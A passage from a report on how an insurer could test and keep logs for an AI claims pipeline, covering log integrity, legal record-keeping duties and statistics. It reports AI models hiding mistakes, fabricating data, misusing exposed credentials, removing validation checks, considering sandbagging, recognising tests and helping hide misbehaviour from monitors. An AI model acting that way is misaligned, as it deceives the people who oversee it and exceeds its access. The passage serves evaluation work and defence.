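| Internal validity | The score misstates what the agent can do | Agents found answers to security puzzles in online blogs; a scoring bug understated one model's result by 16% | The trial claims include the handlers' old decisions |
| External validity | The ability does not carry over to real use | Project maintainers would not have accepted half of the code that passed a benchmark's tests | Customers in the trial all write clear messages |
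| Safety evaluation | The score hides harmful actions | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount | The payment is right, but the letter contains another customer's address |

They also offer four principles for reading logs. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the Event agent confirms storms without weather data. The insurer should first decide how it will use the answer, because that sets the standard of proof. If one such case would stop the approval, the search must miss as few cases as possible, and people can then weed out the false alarms. If the insurer wants to know how often the agent does this, false alarms distort the result just as much as misses.

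The next principle is to confirm that the logs contain what the analysis depends on. For example, without the agent's instructions, a reader can't tell whether the agent was allowed to rely on a newspaper report. The insurer then writes a rule for labeling the runs. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a broad question, reading examples, and narrowing the question until it gives clear conditions. If a language model applies the rule, people should check its labels on runs that weren't used to write the rule.

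The last principle is to relate the labels to the outcomes. If 8% of runs without weather data end in a wrong decision, compared with 2% of other runs, the risk ratio is four. This doesn't prove that the missing data caused the errors, since the weather service may go down during the storms that produce the hardest claims. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or a close equivalent.

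Their case study is the airline part of τ-bench. They used results from 13 models and measured pass∧5, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all five attempts. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which more capable agents did worse, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. Two judge models then read the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, without seeing the official result, and decided whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked the judges' findings by hand.

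Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass∧5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents succeeded on all five attempts at a faulty task about 1.6% of the time.

Removing tasks that agents fail raises the average, so this result depends on whether the researchers judged each task correctly. Another team had already reported many of the same errors, which gives the finding some independent support.

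The logs also showed a weakness that the corrected score did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass∧5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. That ratio is imprecise because it comes from only 13 tasks, and a model did the judging. But real customers do argue about refusals, and an insurer comparing only pass rates would have seen no reason to prefer either model.

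Reading the logs thus raised estimates of what the agents could do but lowered estimates of how well some would cope with customers. Kirgis and colleagues call log analysis necessary for credible evaluation but don't claim that it is sufficient. Log analysis also works only on logged runs.

### Complete within a run

Agents should not write their own logs. The insurer can put a recorder, which is ordinary software, between the agents and everything they use, and route every request through it.

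1. When a run starts, it writes record 1, with the run number, the input and the versions.
2. Before it forwards an agent's request to a model or a tool, it writes the request under the next number.
3. When the reply arrives, it writes the reply under a new number, with a reference to the request. If no reply arrives in time, it writes a timeout instead.
4. When the run ends, it writes a closing record with the total number of records.

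If the log for claim 4417 should have 41 records and record 23 is missing, a record has been lost. If record 17 is a payment request to the bank and no later record refers to it, the log doesn't show whether the money was sent. A missing closing record means the run stopped before it finished.

Sequence numbers can't reveal an action that bypassed the recorder. If the Payment agent had its own password for the bank, it could send money directly and the records would still run from 1 to 41 without a gap, so only the recorder should hold the passwords for the tools. Sequence numbers also don't show that a record is true. If the recorder cuts a long reply short before saving it, the numbers will still have no gap.

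Another way to notice missing records is to learn what a normal run looks like. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a system that does this for five agents processing online orders. Their first method, which raised an alarm whenever an agent produced an unusual number of records, caught only 71% of omissions because healthy agents also work in bursts. They then trained a hidden Markov model, which caught 92.3%. This statistical model treats each agent as moving through phases, such as checking or confirming an order, and learns which records each phase usually produces.

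The remaining 7.7% came mostly from retries and fallbacks that were not in the model's training data. So the method is weakest when something unusual happens, which is also when an assessor most wants the records. It also raises false alarms on ordinary runs, because Pathak and Jain set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the normal training sequences fell below it. If the same share held for 10,000 claims a month, about 500 normal claims would raise an alarm each month.

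Much of this study is simulated. The five agents ran on real language models, but the 5,000 operations in the main test were synthetic, and Pathak and Jain planted rule violations in 5% of them. For the tests with 25 and 50 agents, they generated the record traffic without running any language models. They also collected 12,000 traces from 48 hours of operation with no planted violations. They call these traces production-realistic, but describe the whole evaluation as synthetic scenarios in a controlled environment.

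The 12,000 traces do show how gaps arise without an attacker. The system failed to stop about 37 violations, and in about nine of them a timeout or retry had cut short the record of which agent passed work to which. Pathak and Jain report this as a prevention rate of 99.7%, which they define as the share of violations prevented. But the 37 failures are 0.3% of all traces, so if only some traces contained a violation, the true prevention rate was lower.

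### Complete across runs

Even perfect logs of other runs don't help detect a run that was never logged, so each run should be registered before it starts. When a customer's message arrives, a register outside the pipeline gives it the next run number, and no agent can start work without one. When the run ends, the recorder reports its result to the register. Every evening, the insurer lists the numbers that have no result. After a deadline, these runs count as missing unless they are still in progress or waiting for a handler.

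Each run has to be registered before it starts. If the software creates the log only at the end, a crash leaves neither a result nor any sign that the run happened.

The register doesn't show which runs are missing from it. A run may be missing because a claim arrived by telephone, a mail filter discarded the message, or a developer started the pipeline by hand to try something out. The insurer can find some of these runs by reconciliation, comparing its own records with counts that someone else produced for another purpose.

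| Independent count | Compare with | What a mismatch can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the mail provider delivered | Registered runs | Claims that never got a run | Claims made by telephone |
| Payments on the bank statement | Runs that ended in a payment | Unlogged or duplicate payments | Wrong refusals, which move no money |
| Model calls on the supplier's bill | Logged model calls | Runs that someone started and deleted | Calls made through another account |
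| Letters the postal service collected | Logged decisions | Customers who never got an answer | Letters with the wrong content |

The insurer should match the entries one by one, because totals can agree by accident. If the pipeline paid one customer twice without logging the second payment, and logged another payment of the same amount that never left the bank, the totals would still match.

The bank statement is the strongest of these counts because the bank has no interest in the pipeline's success rate, and customers who don't get their money complain. Refusals have no such outside record, so the insurer has to create its own, for instance by asking a random sample of people who reported a loss whether they received a decision and what it was.

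An insurer can leave out whole trials as well as single runs. If a pipeline fails on 1% of claims, a trial of 300 claims will show no failures about 5% of the time. If the insurer runs five such trials and shows the regulator only the best, there is about a 22% chance that the regulator sees a trial with no failures. The logs of that trial could still be complete and genuine. To prevent this, the insurer can tell the assessor the size and counting rules of each trial before it begins, and report on every trial it announced.

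### Unaltered records

The usual protection against later changes is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice construct another text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the first records, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", then

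h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃),

and so on. Suppose someone changes r₂ from "refused" to "paid". The stored h₂ no longer fits the record. If the person also replaces h₂, then h₃ no longer fits, and so on to the end of the chain. To check a log, the assessor recalculates every hash and compares it with the stored one.

Khan and K S built such a chain from the 45 coding sessions. When they changed one entry in the middle, the check detected it. Five months of one developer's work produced 42,398 entries, and an ordinary laptop checked all of them in about a third of a second.

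A hash chain can miss two kinds of tampering. If someone deletes the last ten records, the remaining hashes still match. Someone who controls the whole log can also change a record and recalculate every later hash. To make both detectable, the insurer can send the latest hash to the assessor every evening. A shortened or recalculated log will then not match the hash in the assessor's files. Records added since the last hash was sent can still be changed undetected, so sending hashes more often gives stronger protection.

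Storing the log outside the pipeline's reach makes it harder to change. The recorder can add records to a separate store but cannot alter or delete them, and the store is run by people who do not build the pipeline. This protects the log against a faulty or misbehaving agent and against most employees, but not if the builders and the store's administrators collude. The evening hash would still expose any changes they made to older records.

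Pathak and Jain add digital signatures. Each agent signs its records with a secret key, so a forger without the key can't write records in that agent's name. Their system detected 98.7% of staged forgeries. When they removed the signatures, the share of rule violations that got through rose from 0.3% to 5.7%. The higher figure varied by about 1.2 percentage points between runs, mainly because the system could not reliably tell old records replayed by an attacker from legitimate repeats. Pathak and Jain accept that the protection fails if someone steals the keys.

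None of these methods can show whether a record was true when the software wrote it. If the Event agent reports a storm that it never looked up, a hash chain will preserve the false report unchanged. Only other records, such as the weather service's own list of requests, can show that the report is false.

### What thirty missing runs do to the bound

Suppose the register shows that 1,000 runs started and the insurer has logs for 970 of them, none of which failed. If it ignores the other 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If it counts all 30 as failures, the bound is about 4%, roughly 13 times as high.

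| What happened in the 30 missing runs | Failures and runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody counts them | 0 of 970 | 0.3% |
| None failed | 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 failed | 3 of 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 15 failed | 15 of 1,000 | 2.3% |
| All failed | 30 of 1,000 | 4% |

More runs barely improve the worst-case bound on the failure rate if the same share of them is missing. With 10,000 runs, 300 of them missing and no failures in the rest, the bound is about 0.03% if the insurer ignores the gap and 3.3% if every missing run failed. The second figure is hardly better than it would be with 1,000 runs and 30 missing. An insurer that wants a worst-case bound below 1% from 1,000 runs can accept at most four missing runs. If 30 are missing, recovering 26 of the logs and finding no failures in them would help more than thousands of additional runs.

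Logs are often lost for the same reasons that runs fail, not at random, so counting all 30 runs with missing logs as failures is less pessimistic than it may look to an insurer when the other 970 runs went well. A crash can stop the recorder along with the agent, and the timeouts and retries in Pathak and Jain's test cut records short in runs where something had already gone wrong. Storage limits also affect the longest runs. In Khan and K S's data, six of the 45 session records were larger than two megabytes, and these six held 48.1% of all the data. A tool that kept only two megabytes per session would have cut only those six.

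The insurer can improve on the worst case with evidence about the missing runs. If the disk was full between 14:00 and 15:00 and every log from that hour is gone, the loss had nothing to do with the claims, and it is reasonable to leave the hour out as long as the weather service worked normally at the time. The insurer can also ask handlers to decide the 30 claims again and compare their answers with the bank statement and the letters customers received. Each claim resolved this way then counts as a success or a failure instead of a missing run. The insurer still won't know how the pipeline reached those decisions, so these runs remain unresolved if the definition of failure includes unacceptable processes.

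Without such evidence, the insurer should count a missing run as a failure. Any other rule rewards it for losing logs.

### What the law requires a firm to record

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logs for AI systems, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. In insurance, this covers AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health cover, so a pipeline for household claims would probably fall outside the rules. They are still the closest thing to an official view of what a log should contain.

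*Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitoring by the provider after the system goes on the market, or to monitoring by the deployer, the organization that uses it. The Act gives a minimum list of contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

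The Act therefore requires logs of certain events rather than complete traces. *Article 12* does not mention individual model calls or proof that no run is missing and that nobody has altered a record. An insurer could satisfy its wording with a log from which an assessor could not calculate a failure rate. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, goes further and recommends logging each use of the model with its context and tracking the versions of the data and the training process.

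Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, as far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Six months may be too short for a certificate, because a failure-rate bound has no evidence behind it once its logs are gone. Huo and colleagues recommend keeping trajectories at least until the rollout is finished. An insurer should keep them for as long as it relies on the result, and for as long as customers can still dispute a decision.

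None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, *Article 12* takes effect on 2 August 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply.

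Until those standards exist, firms have to guess how much detail a log needs. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum that promotes an open-source logging tool, argues for tamper-evident records of every action with consequences. It also asks whether notified bodies, the organizations that assess conformity with EU rules, expect records of each action, records of each session or daily totals. According to the post, deployers report this as their largest uncertainty. That is one developer's impression, not an official position, but *Article 12* does not specify which level of detail is required.

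Medicines regulators have dealt with electronic records for much longer and take alteration more seriously. In the United States, Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when an operator creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. Changes must not hide earlier entries, and the agency can inspect and copy the trail. Part 11 covers only records that other rules already require a firm to keep, such as batch manufacturing records. It does not require a complete trace either, since a firm could document every change to a batch record without keeping the model calls that led an agent to make it. The rule also refers to operators, so a firm that lets an agent edit such records would have to decide how that term applies to the agent.

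### Cost, privacy and unfaithful reasoning

Storing complete logs is cheap, though cost is usually the first objection to them. If each claim's log took up ten megabytes, including photographs, 10,000 claims a month would produce 100 gigabytes of logs, which fits on a small portable drive. Reading the logs costs more. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having strong models read very long logs several times can be too expensive, and that a tester with a fixed budget might prefer to pay for more runs. They reply that the model judging a log reads it only a few times, while an agent has to process its growing record again at every step. They also maintain that reading a few logs closely yields more information than extra runs would.

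Reading existing logs closely may be enough to explain why an agent fails, but a tighter bound on how often it fails requires more runs. The insurer needs to keep the logs of every run to show that none is missing, but readers can concentrate on the failures, the exceptions and a random sample of the rest.

A related objection is that a language model that reads logs is as fallible as the agent it judges. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behavior in a finished record is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The argument is reasonable, but the model's labels still need to be checked against human labels, as Kirgis and colleagues also recommend.

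Privacy is a more serious objection because the most useful logs would also do the most harm if they leaked. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Most of it was in the agent's messages and the commands it sent to tools, because the agent repeated what it had seen. Logs of insurance claims would hold addresses, bank details and photographs of people's homes.

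Their filter removes sensitive material before anything reaches the store, and a search of the resulting record found no passwords or keys. The filter also leaves out all messages, prompts, commands and file contents, which is why the record takes up only 20% of the space of the original. An outsider could use the record to confirm that a check ran after an edit, but not to judge whether the edit was any good. The insurer could use such a record to prove that the pipeline handled claim 4417 in 41 steps, but not that $250 was the right amount.

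Keeping the two kinds of information apart avoids much of this conflict. The insurer removes passwords, since nobody needs them to judge a claim, and stores the customer's message and photographs in an encrypted archive. The main log holds only a hash of each item, calculated with a secret random number so that nobody can guess the contents by trying likely texts. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend anonymizing logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. An assessor can open the archive for a sample of claims and use the hashes to confirm that the contents are unchanged. When the insurer has to delete a customer's data, it deletes the archived item, and the chain stays intact. Nobody can judge the claim again after that, so the outcome check should be finished before the deletion date.

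The remaining objection is that a log of the reasoning language models write before they act might give false assurance if that reasoning can't be trusted. A model may write that it refused a claim because the policy excludes the loss when the deciding factor was something else, such as the customer's poor spelling. Some suppliers also return only a summary of the reasoning.

An outsider can judge the run without believing the model's reasoning, because the policy wording, the weather service's answer and the payment come from outside the model, and the outcome check compares the decision with them. The written reasoning still belongs in the log as a record of what the model wrote. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 considered giving deliberately poor answers in a test before it answered honestly, and its final answers gave no hint of this. Written reasoning is therefore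 strong evidence of a problem when it reveals a bad plan, but only weak evidence that there is no problem when it looks innocent.

If the insurer suspects that spelling affects refusals, it can take claims from the log, correct only the spelling, and run both the original and corrected claims through the pipeline many times. A difference in the refusal rates would show an influence that does not appear in the written reasoning. The test is possible only because the log kept the original message, the instructions and the versions used, and it works only while the supplier still offers the same model.

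## When an observed success rate is informative about reliability

A complete and unaltered log shows how a set of runs went. To predict later runs from it, the insurer has to ask how likely an unreliable pipeline would have been to produce the same record. The less likely that is, the stronger the evidence that the pipeline is reliable. If an unreliable pipeline would have been as likely to produce the record as a reliable one, the record is no evidence of reliability, however long it is.

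### Comparing two failure rates

Suppose the claims pipeline decides n = 100 test claims without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is this probability at one candidate failure rate divided by the probability at another, and it measures how strongly the record supports the first rate over the second.

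| True failure rate | Chance of 100 clean runs | Likelihood ratio of 0.1% against this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 60.6% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 36.6% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 13.3% | 6.8 |
| 5% | 0.6% | about 150 |

The 100 clean runs are strong evidence against an error rate of one claim in 20, because a pipeline with that rate would almost never have such a record. They are weak evidence against a rate of one in 100, since more than a third of pipelines with that rate would do equally well. If the highest acceptable rate p* is 1%, the trial therefore gives the insurer little evidence that the pipeline meets it. After 300 clean runs, the likelihood ratio favoring an error rate of 0.1% over 1% is about 15.

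A likelihood ratio of 15 multiplies the assessor's prior odds in favor of the lower rate by 15. The lower rate is therefore 15 times as probable as the higher one only if the assessor considered the two equally plausible before the trial. An assessor who began with odds of 15 to 1 against the lower rate should now consider the two equally plausible.

Failures count for much more than successes when the rates in question are low. With k failures in n runs, the likelihood ratio of p₁ against p₂ is

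(p₁ / p₂)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If one of the 100 claims fails, the likelihood ratio of a 0.1% failure rate to a 5% rate drops from about 150 to about 3. The ratio of 0.1% to 1% drops from 2.5 to 0.25, so the record is four times as likely under the 1% rate.

The same formula applies to a success rate such as 97%. Three failures in 100 runs are only about 2.3 times as likely at a 5% failure rate as at a 1% rate, so an insurer that sees a 97% success rate in a trial of this size can't tell whether to expect 100 or 500 wrong decisions a month. Thirty failures in 1,000 runs are also a 97% success rate, but they are almost 4,000 times as likely at a 5% failure rate as at a 1% rate.

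These calculations rest on five premises, and so do the confidence bounds from the same records:

1. The outcome check detects failures.
2. The test runs match the operational profile.
3. Nobody selected the record.
4. The pipeline behaves in use as it did under test.
5. Nobody is steering the inputs.

When one of them is false, a bad pipeline usually has a better chance of a good record, and the likelihood ratio shrinks.

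### When the outcome check misses failures

Suppose the claims handlers who check closed claims notice only half of the wrong decisions. A pipeline that gets 2% of claims wrong then appears to get 1% wrong, so a record with no observed failures that seems to bound the failure rate at 1% bounds it at only 2%. In general, if the check catches a share d of failures and the true failure rate is p, the insurer observes a rate of d × p and has to divide any bound on the observed rate by d to get a bound on p.

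| Share of failures the check catches | Upper bound on p after 300 clean runs | Wrong decisions a month within that bound | Likelihood ratio of 0.1% against 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 100 | 15 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 110 | 12 |
| Half | 2% | 200 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 1.3 |

The insurer can estimate d by planting errors. It takes 40 correctly decided claims, makes each decision wrong, and mixes the claims into the handlers' weekly sample. If the handlers catch 20, the best estimate of d is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 66%. A cautious insurer would use 34%, which raises the bound on the failure rate from 2% to almost 3%.

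Planted errors measure only how well handlers catch errors like the planted ones. An employee who invents errors will think of a wrong amount or a misread policy date, but may not think of a claim in which Intake misread a photograph and the handler, working from Intake's summary, had no chance to notice. The insurer should also plant errors taken from real complaints.

The check can also raise false alarms. The faulty answer keys in τ-bench lowered every agent's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that the faulty keys also made agents seem worse at judging their own work, because an agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. False alarms cost the insurer money by making the pipeline look worse than it is, but they do not mislead anyone into approving it.

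A harder case is an agent that hides its mistakes from whoever checks them. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes several examples. When a task outgrows the text a model can process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model added instructions to these summaries to conceal mistakes from the user or to invent missing historical data without disclosing it. In another case, a model looking for earnings figures for a Californian county used an access key that someone had left exposed online. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source.

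OpenAI chooses which incidents to disclose partly for their novelty, so the disclosed incidents don't indicate how common such behavior is. But they show that an outcome check relying on the pipeline's account of its own work is nearly useless against this kind of failure. The handlers need to see the customer's original message and query the weather service themselves.

A new model can also weaken the check without changing the failure rate. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the safety documentation for two OpenAI models. It quotes OpenAI's finding that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An insurer that switched to one of them could see fewer problems in its records only because the agents mentioned fewer.

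Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, applies the same reasoning to tests for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. A clean result is informative only if the tests would reliably have caught the problem. This requires a model that can't evade detection and training that has not accidentally made the bad behavior harder to detect without removing it.

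The second requirement applies to an ordinary claims pipeline too. Suppose the pipeline gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong, and handlers can notice 50 of these errors. The builders correct the cause of every error the handlers report, until the handlers report none. The failure rate has halved, but the check now catches none of the remaining 50 errors, and the record would be clean however many errors there were that handlers can't notice. The insurer therefore has to measure d again after every round of corrections, with new planted errors.

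### When the claims in use differ from those in the trial

A failure rate is an average over the operational profile, so it changes when the mix of claims changes, even if the pipeline handles each kind of claim as well as before. Suppose the pipeline fails on 0.5% of claims when all its outside services work and on 8% when the weather service is overloaded. In a quiet month, when 2% of claims fall in overloaded periods, the failure rate is 0.65%. In a stormy month, when 20% do, it is 2%.

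A trial in the quiet month would probably not reveal the problem, because only about six of 300 test claims would fall in an overloaded period. The pipeline would have a 61% chance of getting all six right.

A kind of claim that never appears in the trial is an even bigger problem. If broken windows make up 10% of claims in use but none of the test claims, the pipeline could fail on every broken-window claim, so its overall failure rate could be above 10% no matter how many test claims it handles correctly.

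Conditions can also lead an agent to behave in ways that never appear when everything works. Sehwag and Siegel (2025) describe PropensityBench in *Crumbling Under Pressure*. The benchmark gives an agent a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. Across the models tested, agents chose the harmful tool in 18.6% of cases without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate without pressure, 2.2%. Under maximum pressure, its rate was 10.5% when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 40.3% when it had an innocent one, although the model had been told about the consequences in both cases.

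These rates don't carry over to insurance, because the models are from 2025, the tasks concern subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the designers built the situations to be tempting. But the Event agent in the claims pipeline faces a similar choice when the weather service repeatedly fails to respond: it can stop the run, or it can assume a storm and finish. An agent that always stopped during a trial with few such failures would have faced that choice only a few times.

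Rabanser and colleagues found less sensitivity to faults. When they made tools fail with 20% probability, most models did almost as well as without the faults. The two results are compatible because a failing tool does the most damage when the agent has a convenient shortcut. The insurer should therefore switch off the weather service for some test claims and check the logs to see whether the agent stopped or guessed.

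The same study found a weakness that matters more to a firm that reads customers' messages. When the researchers had a language model reword each task's instructions in five ways with the same meaning, many models succeeded noticeably less often. If the insurer's employees write the test messages, in complete sentences with all the dates included, the trial will lack much of this variation. Real messages from past customers, including their spelling mistakes, are better test material.

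### When someone has chosen the record

Reporting only the best of several trials weakens an insurer's evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. A single trial of 100 claims with no failures is 2.5 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 1%. If the builders run five trials of 100 claims, the chance of at least one clean trial is almost 100% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so the reported record barely helps distinguish the two rates.

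Restarting the count is also a form of selection, though it looks more innocent. Suppose the builders correct something after each failure, announce a new version, and restart from zero until they reach 100 clean runs in a row. If the corrections achieve nothing, a pipeline with a 1% failure rate needs about 170 runs on average to get there, and one with a 5% rate needs about 3,400. The insurer gets 10,000 claims a month, so even the worse pipeline would usually reach the target within two weeks. The builders may sincerely believe that each correction worked. The assessor should ask how many runs they had planned and how many times they restarted.

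Selection can also happen before the trial. If builders adjust their prompts until the pipeline gets a set of 300 claims right, a trial on the same claims would go well even if the pipeline handled new claims badly.

The model's supplier can do the same thing without the insurer's knowledge. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI systems, but an insurer reading a supplier's published scores has the same difficulty because it doesn't know what the supplier trained on. Claims that arrived after the supplier released the model and that the builders have never seen avoid both problems.

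### What a success rate leaves out

A pipeline with a 2% failure rate could fail consistently on one kind of claim or at random across all claims. It could also flag its doubtful decisions or report equal confidence in all of them. To measure such differences, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous.

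| Dimension | Question | Metrics | Example from the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | The same claim gets the same decision twice |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | The weather service reports dates in a new format |
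| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate whether it is right? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Doubtful claims go to a handler |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm | A letter contains another customer's address |

Calibration means that when an agent is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared difference between confidence and result.

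The researchers tested their 15 models on the sound τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench in all models, which should worry anyone who wants an agent to calculate payments.

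Outcome consistency has the simplest formula. If the agent attempts each of T tasks several times, and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that failed, then

C = (1/T) × Σ (1 − 2pₜ)².

A task contributes 1 to C if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half the attempts fail. Suppose the pipeline attempts three claims five times each and succeeds five times on the first, four times on the second and never on the third. The contributions are 1, 0.36 and 1, so C is 0.79, and the success rate is 60%. A pipeline that succeeds four times out of five on every claim has a success rate of 80% but a C of only 0.36.

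The formula is meant to ignore whether the agent is right, so a task the agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Knowing that a failure is consistent is useful because builders can find and correct the recurring error or route such claims to a handler. With few attempts, however, the formula overstates the agent's consistency. An agent that succeeds on a task exactly half the time should contribute 0, but with five attempts it contributes 0.2 on average, because five attempts cannot split evenly.

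The overall score is more open to objection. It is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, each of which is largely independent of accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on the same 5% of tasks, always fails on the rest in the same way, and knows which are which would score a perfect 1 but be useless. A critic could also object to counting the order of an agent's actions, since a claims pipeline does nothing wrong by checking the weather before the policy on one run and after it on the next. There is also no special justification for weighting the three components equally.

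Rabanser and colleagues anticipate much of this. They call their metrics and weights subjective design choices, and advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application. They also leave safety out of the average so that an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time cannot make up for it with good scores elsewhere.

In the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy, "reliability" means something other than a low failure rate. A model that gets more tasks right has a lower failure rate on those tasks, but the insurer can't infer that its remaining errors have become easier to predict or less harmful. For a pipeline with no reviewer, discrimination may be the most valuable of the twelve metrics, because it determines how well the pipeline can stall on the claims it would get wrong. Discrimination improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

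### When a model recognizes a test

If a model can tell testing from real use, it is hard to establish that the pipeline will behave in use as it did under test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model may recognize a test from details such as a simulated bank that confirms every transfer instantly, or customers who all live on the same street.

According to OpenAI documentation quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These signs are only a partial measure, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

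Recognizing a test affects how models behave, though not always in the expected direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often reason about what a test is looking for, which the company calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The company suggests that models' beliefs about what a test is testing help explain the gap. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models.

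The insurer needs the failure rate itself, not just a correct ranking, and it can't correct for recognition without knowing whether recognizing a test raises or lowers the measured rate. The dangerous case is a pipeline that takes more care when it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes 80% of the trial claims and never fails on them. Only the other 20% are informative about its ordinary behavior, so 300 clean runs give a bound of 5% instead of 1%, just as if the outcome check had caught only one failure in five.

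Most of the evidence on whether agents recognize tests comes from tests of misbehavior, which contain something unusual, such as a warning or an obstacle that gives the agent a reason to break a rule. A claim for spoiled food stands out less. But the insurer's most informative test claims are the unusual ones, such as those with the weather service switched off, and these are also the easiest to recognize as tests.

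OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by replaying real conversations, with the users' identities removed, and having different models continue from the same point. For tasks that need tools, another language model simulates the tools' outputs using a record of the original session. The company concedes that inconsistencies in these outputs can reveal the simulation, and that newer models may detect tests that earlier ones did not.

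The insurer has an easier solution because its customers send it new claims every day. It can run the pipeline on live claims alongside its handlers, using the real policy database and weather service and blocking only the final transfer. Customers still receive the handlers' decisions. Nothing in the run differs from real use until the Payment agent tries to send the money. The transfer needs a separate test with small real payments.

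### Whether the record understates the worst risks

Even when all the premises hold, a record provides almost no information about the rarest failures. Suppose the pipeline sends one customer's bank details to other customers once in 10,000 claims. A trial of 300 claims has a 97% chance of missing this failure, so a clean trial is almost as likely if the failure exists as if it doesn't. Somebody has to search for such failures, because insurers can't wait for them to appear in the record.

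OpenAI uses auditor agents that change a model's tasks and surroundings, observe its response, and adapt the next attempt. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in normal use, because the auditors choose the conditions that produce it.

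The monitoring system needs the same treatment, because a record of no alarms is informative only if the system reliably detects failures. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behavior and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. METR argues that because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, firms should treat the tools that monitor them as security-critical infrastructure. In the claims pipeline, this applies most to the recorder.

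Outsiders need access to do this work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before release could not have caught the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Both points apply to an insurer that invites an assessor only for the last trial.

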